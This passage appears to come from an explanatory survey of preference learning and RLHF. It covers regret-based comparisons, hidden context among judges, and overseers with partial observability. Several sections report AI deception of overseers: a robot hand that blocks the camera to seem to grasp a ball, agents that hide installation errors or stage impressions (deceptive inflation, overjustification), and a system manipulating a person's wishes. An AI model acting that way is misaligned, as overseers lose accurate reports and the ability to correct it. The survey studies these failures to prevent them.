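regret = V*(start) − [ rewards in the fragment + V*(end) ],

where V* is the highest return available from a state onwards. Speeding towards the wall has high regret because the car ends up in a much worse position than it started in. When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues calculate regret from the expected results of each action, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

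They prove that unlimited comparisons by regret identify the set of optimal policies, even if the judge never errs. Comparisons by return can fail in three situations. The first is when an errorless judge faces a gamble. The second is when a task can end early and the judge compares only fragments of equal length. Adding a constant to the reward for every step then changes no comparison, but it can turn a penalty of 1 per step into a bonus of 1, so an agent that should hurry to its goal will avoid it forever. The third is when the judge compares only single steps, which give no information about the discount factor. The stronger result for fragments in the table avoids the last two problems by allowing fragments of different lengths and assuming the discount factor is known.

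A judge comparing by regret would give the same answers with reward A as with reward B, because the two rewards differ by potential shaping, which doesn't change regret. The analyst would know what the robot should do at the current discount factor, but not at a different one.

To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid, with rewards expressed in dollars. They collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who understood the task. The geometric mean probability of people's choices was 57 percent under the regret model, 54 percent under the return model and 50 percent under guessing. The regret model's advantage was small, but with small training sets it more often led to near-optimal driving. With large training sets, both models did well. The regret model assumes that judges recognise optimal behaviour when they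 see it, which is less likely in harder tasks.

### Judges who want different things

RLHF usually combines comparisons from many people into one dataset and fits a single reward model to it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the comparisons but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made them or which instructions that person followed.

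Suppose 60 percent of judges value answer A 1 unit more than answer B, and 40 percent value B 10 units more than A. If nobody makes mistakes, A wins the vote by 60 to 40. But the average difference in value, A minus B, is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4,

so B has the higher mean value. Now suppose the majority prefers A by 10 units and the minority prefers B by only 1. The average difference becomes 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6 in favour of A, and the vote is still 60 to 40. Both populations belong to the compatible set, so votes between A and B can't show which answer has the higher mean value.

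Errors by individual judges would change the percentages without solving the problem. With Bradley-Terry errors, A would get only 44 percent of the votes in the first population, because judges who weakly prefer A would often choose B. If the majority preferred A by 3 units instead of 1, A would get 57 percent, although B would still have the higher mean. The analyst sees only one percentage, which depends on both the size of each group and how strongly its members feel.

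Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version for judges who don't err. Any algorithm that learns only from comparisons, however many it gets, will rank mean values wrongly for some population. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which spares the majority a minor inconvenience but deprives poorer students of information they badly need.

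Comparisons do recover the order of the mean values if each judge's departures from the mean are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option. This is plausible when judges differ because of random slips, but not when they belong to groups with opposed interests. The mean is also not always the right target, because it can be swayed by the people with the most extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to them could be dangerous.

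With more than two options, standard preference learning ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the vote against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for judges who see pairs chosen uniformly at random. As a result, the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers are in the dataset. Suppose the 60/40 population also judges C, a slightly worse version of B. The majority ranks the answers A, B, C and the minority ranks them B, C, A. A gets 60 percent against each of the others. B gets 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C, for an average of 70, so B ranks first, although no judge has changed their mind about A and B. If C had been a slightly worse version of A instead, A would have ranked first with an average of 80 to B's 40.

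*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the finding to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. According to the paper, the best single model for a mixed population is trained on the average reward across types of user, but training it this way requires information about the judges that anonymous comparisons don't include.

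Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of hidden context in a public dataset where half the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7 percent of these prompts, compared with 52.4 percent for one trained only on the helpfulness comparisons and 25.1 percent for one trained on both.

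They then trained models that estimate a range of values for each answer instead of one number. The ranges were wider on the combined data, which showed that something was missing. When one of these models scored each answer by the bottom of its range, it scored the harmful answer higher for only 13.4 percent of prompts. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the standard model. A method like this can detect disagreement and score answers cautiously, but it can't recover mean values that the comparisons do not determine.

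A vote of 60 to 40 for A over B may reflect disagreement between judges, but it would also result if 20 percent of judges preferred A and the other 80 percent saw no difference, had to pick one, and split evenly. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when comparison data can separate lasting differences between judges from answers such as "neither" that a forced choice hides.

### Three options instead of two

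Offering judges a third option can reveal differences that no set of two-way choices would show. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers an unlimited number of users who each make one choice. Each user values an answer by a weighted sum of its known features, such as relevance or style. The analyst wants to know how the weights vary across users.

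If half the users weight the features one way and the other half weight them exactly the opposite way, every two-way vote ties. Votes would also tie if nobody cared about any of the features, so the analyst can't distinguish a sharply divided population from an indifferent one.

Suppose users choose among a blunt, a neutral and a gentle answer. Half the users value the blunt answer at 2, the neutral one at 0 and the gentle one at −2, and the other half have the opposite values. In the three-option version of the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. The blunt and gentle answers each get 44 percent of the choices, and the neutral one gets 12 percent. If every user were indifferent, each answer would get a third.

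Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from econometrics, where Jeremy Fox and co-authors proved it in 2012. One choice among at least three options per user is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights under these conditions:

- Value is a weighted sum of known features, and choices follow the exponential rule.
- The features of every option vary over a continuous range that includes zero.
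- The options that users see do not depend on their preferences.
- Very large weights are rare enough that the distribution's moments determine it. Normal and uniform distributions satisfy this.

When these conditions hold, the analyst can also calculate mean values, but can still infer the sizes of preferences only from the judges' errors. If the judges in the 60/40 example never erred, their choices among three answers would reveal more about the order of their preferences, but not whether they preferred an answer by 1 unit or by 10.

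Two-way choices can also work if each user makes enough of them, meaning at least as many sufficiently varied comparisons as there are features. Chidambaram and colleagues consider this unrealistic for the reward models that developers use.

They tested three-way choices on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice, and an algorithm had to sort the users into types and train a language model for each type. With two-way choices, the models for the opposite personalities predicted preferences with 51.5 and 55.0 percent accuracy, little better than guessing. Three-way choices raised both to 58.4 percent, while accuracy for the third personality fell from 65.1 to 63.4 percent. The improvement closed only part of the gap to models trained on plentiful data with the true personalities labelled, which reached between 71 and 77 percent.

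### One judge and many questions

The 60/40 problem can arise even with a single judge, who may find one model slightly better on most questions and another much better on the rest. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine a model that corrects a dangerous medical error, worth 100, and another that improves the style of two other answers, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two comparisons out of three. They prove that no algorithm can always select the best available model if it learns only which answer is better.

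In principle, the Bradley-Terry model can be used to infer how much better one answer is than another from how often judges choose it. But Whitfill and Slocum note that judges would choose the better answer almost every time, whether the other one had an obvious spelling mistake or gave dangerous medical advice, so these frequencies would reveal little about which flaw is worse. Datasets also typically contain only one comparison of any two answers, which isn't enough to show how often judges would choose each one.

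Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. These took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than simple comparisons. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56 percent lower squared error than a model trained on comparisons. However, the payments were hypothetical, and some advantage was to be expected because the first model was trained on the same kind of data used in the test.

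Better comparisons would not remove the problem. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, assume that the developer can get unlimited, error-free comparisons on any question. They treat a language model as a collection of m strategies for answering questions, and training as learning when to use each one. The model can't recognise the best strategy for every question, so it needs strategies that do well across many. They prove that, for any starting model and any training method that uses only comparisons, there is some objective on which the trained model does worse than the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m.

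Training on comparisons is most likely to discourage strategies that are reliably good but seldom the best. Zhao and colleagues give the example of backtracking, in which a model rechecks its work and changes course. Backtracking helps on hard problems, but on any one problem a direct solution that happens to be correct looks better. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct one that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human judge, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Training on such judgments would discourage a useful strategy, though human judges might respond differently, especially if told not to penalise backtracking.

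Zhao and colleagues also show that errors help only if they take the right form. Suppose a judge chooses A with probability u(A) / [u(A) + u(B)]. The percentages then reveal the ratio of the values instead of the difference. A question whose answers are worth 0.9 and 0.3 produces the same percentages as one whose answers are worth 0.09 and 0.03, so the analyst can't tell which question matters more. The guaranteed worst-case factor for this kind of judge grows in proportion to m.

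A few numerical ratings make a large difference. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that uses them to keep the factor below a constant, and the number of ratings it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of m. The ratings could flag especially bad answers or state how strong a preference is, but they have to track true value. No one has yet settled how to collect such ratings in practice.

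### Decisions made under uncertainty

People also show how strongly they care about something when they make decisions without knowing the outcome. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of a government that must decide whether to quarantine a traveller. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, every government would let the traveller go, so the decision reveals nothing about a government's priorities. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the government weighs public health against freedom of movement.

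In their model, the correct decision is either yes or no, and yes is correct with probability q given the evidence the decision-maker sees. A wrong yes brings a loss of c, and a wrong no brings a loss of 1 − c. (Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so they can be scaled to add up to 1.) The expected loss is c(1 − q) for saying yes and (1 − c)q for saying no, so the best rule is to say yes whenever q is at least c.

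If an emergency doctor treats patients with a 12 percent chance of a heart attack but not those with an 8 percent chance, the doctor's c must lie between 0.08 and 0.12. If c is 0.10, the doctor considers missing a heart attack nine times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily.

To estimate c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how many cases fall close to the threshold. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c = 1, and 185 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.02 with 95 percent confidence. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, the analyst needs 1,845. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If every case is clear-cut, p_c is 0 and no number of decisions is enough.

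The doctor does not have to use all the evidence. If the analyst knows that the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, the same bound holds with probabilities based on those two measurements. If the analyst doesn't know what the doctor ignores, c can still be identified under an additional smoothness condition, but the number of decisions needed grows roughly with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Assuming only that the doctor's decisions are close to optimal is not enough to identify c, even with unlimited data.

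Laidlaw and Russell assume that the decision-maker minimises expected cost, which people often fail to do, and that the analyst knows the true probabilities. They also assume that the doctor weighs the evidence correctly. Suppose the doctor starts treating patients when their chance of a heart attack reaches 10 percent, but mistakenly believes that chance is 20 percent. An analyst who uses the true probability would conclude that the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the doctor considers it four times as bad.

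## Correcting for what the overseer wrongly believes happened

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which clip came closer to the goal. As OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes, the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to grasp the ball. People approved of these clips, so training reinforced the behavior. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

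That remedy works only if developers know what the evaluators are missing and can show it to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a correction that doesn't change what the evaluators see. The people who approved of the robot hand were right that a grasp would be good and wrong only about whether one had happened. An analyst who knows this can attribute their approval to the grasp they believed they saw rather than to the hand's actual position.

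The forward map then needs an extra step. The agent's behaviour determines what the overseer sees, which determines what they believe happened, and their judgment depends on that belief. A belief model describes how the overseer forms that belief from what they see.

An analyst who treats the approval as approval of a grasp avoids rewarding the trick, but still doesn't know what value to assign it. To learn that, the analyst needs other judgments, perhaps of a clip filmed from the side, where people can see that the hand is empty. A belief model can rule out a false conclusion without identifying the true one, so the analyst has to check again which values fit the judgments.

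### When good logs earn the reward

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when developers use ordinary RLHF and ignore the gap between what the overseer sees and what occurred. Let s be a whole course of behaviour, G(s) its return and o the part the overseer observes, such as a log file. On seeing o, the overseer assigns a probability B(s|o) to each course of behaviour that might have produced it. To this overseer, the log is worth the average

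G_B(o) = Σ B(s|o) G(s),

where the sum runs over all courses s. The overseer then compares two logs by the Bradley-Terry rule, using G_B in place of the true return.

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the overseer saw everything. If a given course of behaviour always produces the same log, the reward model learns to assign that behaviour the value the overseer infers from the log. The agent is then trained to produce logs that look good. Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimization leads to the same result.

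The main example is an agent that installs software on a user's computer. It first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which earns 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. Success earns another 10 points, and failure loses 5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. Hiding a failure loses 1 more point, because the user would rather know about it.

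If the log shows the drivers but not CUDA, either the agent stopped after installing the drivers, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. The user's suspicion is the probability they assign to the hidden failure. The table shows each option's true expected return, then its expected return as it appears to the user, for two of the settings that Lang and colleagues tested.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return, 50% chance of success | Apparent return, suspicion 0.5 | True return, 10% chance of success | Apparent return, suspicion 0.9 |
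|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first setting, the agent should try CUDA and log any errors, but hiding them looks better and RLHF selects that instead. A more suspicious user would prevent this. If hiding a failure costs an extra r, concealment looks best whenever the user's suspicion is below

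5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, whatever the chance of success, honest logging looks better only if the user thinks a hidden failure is more than 83 percent likely. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents at many combinations of penalty and suspicion, and the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts.

In the second setting, the user is suspicious enough to deter concealment, which creates a different problem. The CUDA installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But stopping leaves the same log as a hidden failure, and the suspicious user assumes the agent hid one. The agent therefore attempts the installation anyway, because the user will judge it less harshly for a visible failure than for a suspected hidden one.

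Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways in which ordinary RLHF can go wrong here, apart from combinations of them. A policy's apparent return equals its true return, plus the average amount by which the overseer overestimates it, minus the average amount by which the overseer underestimates it:

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Suppose RLHF selects a policy that looks better than the truly best policy but is actually worse. The selected policy has a lower J and a higher J_obs, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Either the overseer overestimates it more or underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, as when the agent hides errors. They call the second overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to make a better impression. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to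 plan the next week's.

An agent may do this even when the log is honest and informative. In another of their examples, the agent installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, a package called NumPy. When NumPy installs successfully, it normally leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried. If the user assumes that no message means success, the agent skips NumPy and gets credit for installing it anyway. If the user is too doubtful, the agent turns on long progress messages that the user doesn't want to read.

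This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive, because training favours whatever behaviour gets the best ratings. It can also happen when the overseer is sensible. An overseer who knew exactly how the agent chooses its actions and reasoned perfectly about the consequences would avoid the problem, but wouldn't need any logs to work out the policy's value.

### What a correct belief model leaves open

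An analyst who knows B can put it into the forward map and look for returns that would have produced the overseer's choices. Lang and colleagues' next theorem describes the compatible set when the number of comparisons is unlimited. A return function G̃ is compatible with the choices if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ.

Here c is a constant that doesn't affect what the agent should do. The kernel, ker B, contains every change to the returns that leaves the overseer's valuation of every log the same. The image, im Γ, contains every change that altering the rewards of individual states could produce, since a return has to be a sum of such rewards. Lang and colleagues call the intersection of these two sets the ambiguity.

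The ambiguity can be dangerous. When CUDA installs successfully, the log shows the same success message whether the agent hid errors or logged them. Suppose the user thinks the two equally likely. The true return from success is 11 in either case, but returns of 21 with errors hidden and 1 with errors logged have the same average, so the user's choices would fit both pairs equally well. If installation has a 50 percent chance of success, the second pair gives hiding errors an expected return of 8 and logging them −1.5. An agent trained on that pair would hide errors even if the analyst had modelled the user's beliefs perfectly. Unlike the ambiguity from potential shaping, this one leaves the analyst unsure which policy is best.

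The NumPy example avoids this ambiguity because other logs supply the missing value, even though a quiet success and no attempt still leave identical logs. The user can judge a NumPy installation that failed after Python was in place, one that failed without Python, and an agent that did nothing. The difference in value between the two failures is the value of having Python. Adding this to the value of doing nothing gives the value of installing Python and stopping. The analyst can then subtract that value, weighted by how likely the user thinks that outcome is, from the value of the ambiguous log and find what a quiet success is worth.

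Lang and colleagues tested the correction on simulated users whose beliefs the researchers had chosen. They fitted a reward to the users' exact choice probabilities and computed the best policy for it. The corrected version found the truly best policy in three of four settings where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors because of the remaining ambiguity. Some ambiguity also remained in one of the three successful settings, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

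Optimizing a compatible return can even be worse than making no correction. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent that does so causes more harm than one trained by ordinary RLHF to look good. They suggest that learning algorithms should act conservatively across the compatible set, as Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case rule does. It may also be cheaper to avoid the problem, for instance by paying for a few evaluations in which the overseer sees everything and combining them with many in which the overseer sees only the log.

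### Describing behaviour by its features

The matrix B needs a probability for every possible course of behaviour given every possible log. No user has beliefs that detailed about a computer's entire state, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge. For practical work, they suggested modelling what people believe about the features of the situation that matter to them. Lang and Forré developed this into a general theory.

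They describe behaviour by a list of features, such as whether the agent did its task and how much damage it caused. Three sets of numbers then connect behaviour with judgment:

- λ(s) lists the true strength of each feature in a course of behaviour s.
- ε(o) lists the strength that the overseer believes each feature had, after observing o.
- R lists how much the overseer values one unit of each feature.

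The true return and the overseer's valuation both weight the features by R, but they use different strengths:

G(s) = Σ Rᵢ λᵢ(s)  and  G_B(o) = Σ Rᵢ εᵢ(o).

The analyst knows λ and ε, uses ε to infer R from the overseer's judgments, and then uses R and λ to calculate the value of what really happened. For the robot hand, the features might be "grasps the ball" and "blocks the view of the ball". The deceptive clip has λ = (0, 1) and ε = (1, 0), meaning that the hand only blocks the view but the overseer believes it grasps the ball, so the analyst attributes the overseer's approval to grasping.

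This assumes that the overseer's values are right even where the beliefs are wrong, and that the analyst knows how a valuation leads to a choice or a rating. (If that rule is unknown too, the problem is harder.)

### Hidden damage

Suppose an AI agent tidies a company's files. Completing the task is worth 3, and damage the agent hides is worth −5. The analyst doesn't know either number. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the overseer rates each run directly on the scale of returns.

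One run leaves a clean log. The overseer believes that the agent did the task and caused no damage, so ε = (1, 0), and rates the run 3. Another run also completes the task but leaves some odd entries, and the overseer thinks it equally likely that there was damage and that there wasn't. For this run ε = (1, 0.5), and the rating is 3 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5. The analyst has two equations:

R₁ = 3
R₁ + 0.5 R₂ = 0.5.

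The solution is R₁ = 3 and R₂ = −5. Suppose a third run damages files but leaves a clean log. The overseer would rate it 3, like any other run with that log. Its true features are (1, 1), so the analyst values it at 3 − 5 = −2. The corrected reward therefore trains the agent to avoid this behavior, which ordinary RLHF would train it to repeat.

This works even if the overseer caught no damage and the suspicious run was harmless. The overseer only had to believe that damage was possible and lower the rating accordingly.

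If every log were clean, the analyst would have only the first equation. Any damage value, whether −5, 0 or +100, would then fit the ratings, because the overseer would never have thought of damage and so would have expressed no opinion about it.

Lang and Forré write the remaining ambiguity as

Λ(ker E ∩ V).

E is the linear map from feature values to the overseer's valuations of what they observed, and ker E contains the changes in feature values that leave those valuations the same. With only clean logs, it contains every change in the value of damage. V is the set of feature values that the analyst considers possible before seeing any judgments. Λ maps feature values to true returns, so it maps the remaining changes to differences that matter for what the agent should do. If no run ever caused damage, Λ would map every change in the value of damage to zero, and not knowing that value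 would do no harm.

A suitable V can replace missing judgments. Suppose the agent could damage either of two databases, and the overseer has been suspicious about the first but has never thought about the second. The ratings give a value only for damage to the first. If the analyst assumes that both databases matter equally, V contains only lists that give both kinds of damage the same value, which removes the ambiguity. The conclusion about the second database depends entirely on that assumption.

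The earlier result on logs is the special case where every course of behaviour is its own feature and V contains only returns that are sums of rewards for individual states.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the ambiguity is zero. The analyst can check this before collecting any ratings. A sufficient condition is that the overseer's beliefs span the true feature combinations, meaning that the analyst can write the true features of every run as a weighted sum of believed ones. For the damaged run,

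(1, 1) = 2 × (1, 0.5) − 1 × (1, 0).

Applying the same weights to the ratings gives its value, 2 × 0.5 − 3 = −2, without calculating R. So the overseer's beliefs don't have to be accurate about the damaged run or any other run, as long as they vary enough.

The overseer can compare runs instead of rating them. The clean run is worth 2.5 more than the suspicious one, so under the Bradley-Terry model the overseer prefers it 92 percent of the time. That rate is enough to infer the −5 for damage. Inferring the value of doing the task would require another comparison, with a run in which the agent left the task undone.

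Lang and Forré give a similar example in which an evaluator doesn't notice a vulnerability in a program, then a variant in which the analyst can infer its value. The YAML importer would match the first example if its user never thought about attackers. The analyst could start to infer the importer's value if the user had one extra thought, such as a vague worry about uploaded files, and the analyst knew how strong that worry was.

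### When the analyst misjudges the belief

The analyst cannot observe the overseer's belief, and small changes in it can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the overseer sees the suspicious log and assigns a probability of 0.25 to damage, but the analyst still assumes 0.5. The overseer's rating is 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1.75. The analyst divides the drop of 1.25 by 0.5 and infers a damage value of −2.5 instead of −5. The analyst therefore scores the damaged run at 3 − 2.5 = +0.5, and an agent with no better option would be trained to cause the damage.

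In the table, the analyst always assumes a belief of 0.5.

| Overseer's real belief in damage | Rating of the suspicious run | Inferred value of damage | Inferred value of the damaged run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −0.75 | −7.5 | −4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −5 | −2 |
| 0.49 | 0.55 | −4.9 | −1.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | −3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | −2.5 | 0.5 |

The inferred value of damage is the true value multiplied by the overseer's real belief and divided by the belief the analyst assumed. An analyst who underestimates the overseer's suspicion makes the agent too cautious. Overestimating it is worse, because it makes damage seem less bad than it is, and the sign is wrong whenever the real belief is below 0.3.

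The row for 0.49 illustrates a more reassuring theorem by Lang and colleagues. If a belief model leaves no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. The bound on the error in returns is proportional to the error in the beliefs, but it also grows when the beliefs barely distinguish between possibilities. Suppose the assumed belief in damage is at most 0.05, even after the most suspicious log. If the real belief after that log is 0.04, the error is again 0.01, but the inferred value of damage is −4, compared with −4.9 in the row for 0.49.

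Noise in the ratings grows in the same way. With an assumed and real belief of 0.05, the weighted sum for the damaged run becomes

(1, 1) = 20 × (1, 0.05) − 19 × (1, 0).

The suspicious run should get a rating of 2.75. If the overseer carelessly gives it 2.95, the error grows from 0.2 to 4, and the damaged run scores +2. The belief model is complete at both 0.05 and 0.5, so completeness alone doesn't guarantee a usable answer.

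More ratings sometimes reveal that a belief model is wrong. Suppose the overseer catches the agent damaging files in a fourth run. The belief in damage is then 1, and the rating of −2 implies a damage value of −5. For the analyst who inferred −2.5 from the suspicious run, no single value fits both ratings, so the compatible set is empty.

Rating additional suspicious runs might not expose the error. Suppose the real beliefs in two such runs are 0.25 and 0.1, but the analyst assumes 0.5 and 0.2. The ratings are 1.75 and 2.5, and a damage value of −2.5 fits both perfectly. The analyst can't detect an error that inflates every suspicion by the same factor until the overseer rates a run where the belief is known for certain. Cases with visible damage are therefore very useful to the analyst. Some developers would train on these easy cases alone, which is a separate strategy.

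### Belief models that cover the true one

An exact belief model would require the analyst to know which features the overseer thinks about and how strongly the overseer believes in each. Lang and Forré require only that the analyst's belief model cover the true one. This means that whatever the overseer's values are, some list of values for the analyst's features reproduces both the true returns and the overseer's valuations. If the analyst's model is also complete, any feature values that fit the overseer's judgments give the correct returns.

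The analyst's features can differ from the overseer's and outnumber them. Suppose the analyst lists deleted files and changed settings as separate features, while the overseer thinks only of damage and counts each deletion or change as one unit. Valuing the task at 3 and each deletion or change at −5 reproduces everything that the overseer's own two values would. One model covers another if a single linear rule translates the first model's features into the second's, both for what happened and for what the overseer believes happened.

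Extra features make covering easier but completeness harder. When the model separates two kinds of harm, one suspicious run is no longer enough for completeness. If the overseer suspected only deleted files, the ratings give no information about changed settings. With a two-feature model, which treats both as damage, the same ratings would have been enough to find the answer. The analyst has to get more varied judgments or restrict V.

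Lang and Forré propose getting a rich enough set of features from foundation models, which are large models, such as language models, trained on broad data. These models compute long lists of numbers, called activations, as they process an input, and the activations can serve as the features. One set of activations, replacing λ, would represent the agent's full behaviour. Another, replacing ε, would represent what the overseer believes after seeing only part of that behaviour. The developer would use the overseer's judgments to fit a linear reward to the second set, then apply that reward to the first set to train the agent, without anyone having to write down what the overseer cares about.

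The proposal assumes that the overseer's features are linear functions of the activations. Many researchers who study the internals of language models work with a similar hypothesis, that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. But a feature can be present in a network without being linear. Suppose the overseer thinks that deleting files or changing settings ruins a run, and that doing both is no worse than doing one. No fixed values for the two features can express this, because if each were worth −5, a run with both would lose 10 instead of 5. The model would need another feature for runs in which both happened.

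Linearity in what happened is also not enough, because the same rule has to hold for the activations that represent the overseer's beliefs. This could fail when the foundation model is more perceptive than the overseer. Given the odd log entries, the model might represent damage as 50 percent likely when the overseer would say 25. If the developer used those activations as the overseer's beliefs, they would make the error in the last row of the table and reward the agent for hidden damage. The developer has to get the model to represent a less informed person's view and find out whether it does.

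Lang and Forré ran no experiments on the proposal, and their theory requires the belief model to cover the true one exactly. A real foundation model is likely to cover it only approximately at best, and they leave open what happens in that case. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of the proposal, so the best experimental evidence for belief models is still the trial on simulated users, whose beliefs the analyst knew from having set them.

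Later related work has addressed other problems. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) bounds how much a reward learned from comparisons is affected by errors in the learning system's estimates of a hidden state, rather than by errors in the overseer's beliefs. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing belief models need belief states specified by hand, which do not transfer to open-ended agent tasks. Covering models are meant to meet that objection.

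Wu and colleagues' coding benchmark suggests a way to test this correction. Evaluators would rate programs after seeing only the functional results, and a foundation model would estimate what each evaluator believed about security. The hidden security tests would then show whether the corrected reward ranks a vulnerable program below a safe one when the evaluators could not tell them apart.

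## When the overseer's way of choosing is itself unknown

The Bradley-Terry model and perfect optimality are both assumptions about how a judge turns values into choices, and people don't follow either exactly. They forget things, plan only a few steps ahead and repeat the same mistakes, so it would be useful to infer both their values and their decision rule from their behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal both. They call the decision rule a planner. It takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so it covers everything rational, biased or forgetful about how someone pursues what they want. A planner p and a reward R together explain an observed policy π if

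p(R) = π.

### Three explanations of one choice

Suppose an overseer reads two summaries, A and B, and picks A. At least three pairs of planner and reward explain this.

| How the overseer chooses | Reward for A | Reward for B | What the overseer would want next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | A |
| Takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | B |
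| Takes A whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like these degenerate. Observing more choices would not rule them out. If the overseer next picks D over C, the analyst can give D a reward of 1 for the rational overseer and −1 for the anti-rational one, and add "takes D" to the habits of the indifferent one. When an agent's decision rule is known, observing the agent in a second environment can often settle its reward, but here it only adds choices that all of these pairs can fit.

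Any reward function can explain any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and behaves that way. Without assumptions about the planner, every reward function is therefore compatible with the overseer's behaviour, and planning for the worst case achieves little. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, an assistant that chooses A for the overseer could lose 2, and so could one that chooses B. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy an AI system follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

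The ambiguity also affects what counts as manipulation. The post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a button marked X, then switches to a second button. The agent may want whichever button X selects, or it may want the first button throughout and act against its wishes because of X. An advertisement that gets people to buy something can be interpreted in the same two ways.

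Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI system may gain by manipulating a person's wishes even if it thinks the changed wishes are very unlikely to be the ones that count. Suppose a person left alone would get a value of 10. If the system changed what the person pursues, the result would be worth 9 by the original wishes but 200 by the new ones, which are easy to satisfy. A system that thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the new wishes count expects 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200 = 10.91 from interfering, which is more than 10, so it interferes.

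### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer a simple one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any pair that explains the policy also yields a program for the policy, which only has to apply the planner to the reward. So

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant.

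An analyst can also build each degenerate pair from the policy with a few more instructions, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else". So

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + a small constant.

Together, these inequalities mean that no explanation is much simpler than the degenerate ones, not even the intended pair, which matches human judgments of what the person wants and where they go wrong.

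Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that the intended pair is equally simple, because it has to contain information that the behaviour does not. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair has to state how much of each payment was bias. People also disagree about how to explain behaviour and what counts as rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people who discussed a well-known puzzle about gambles sometimes changed their minds about which answer was rational. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part only as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable pair.

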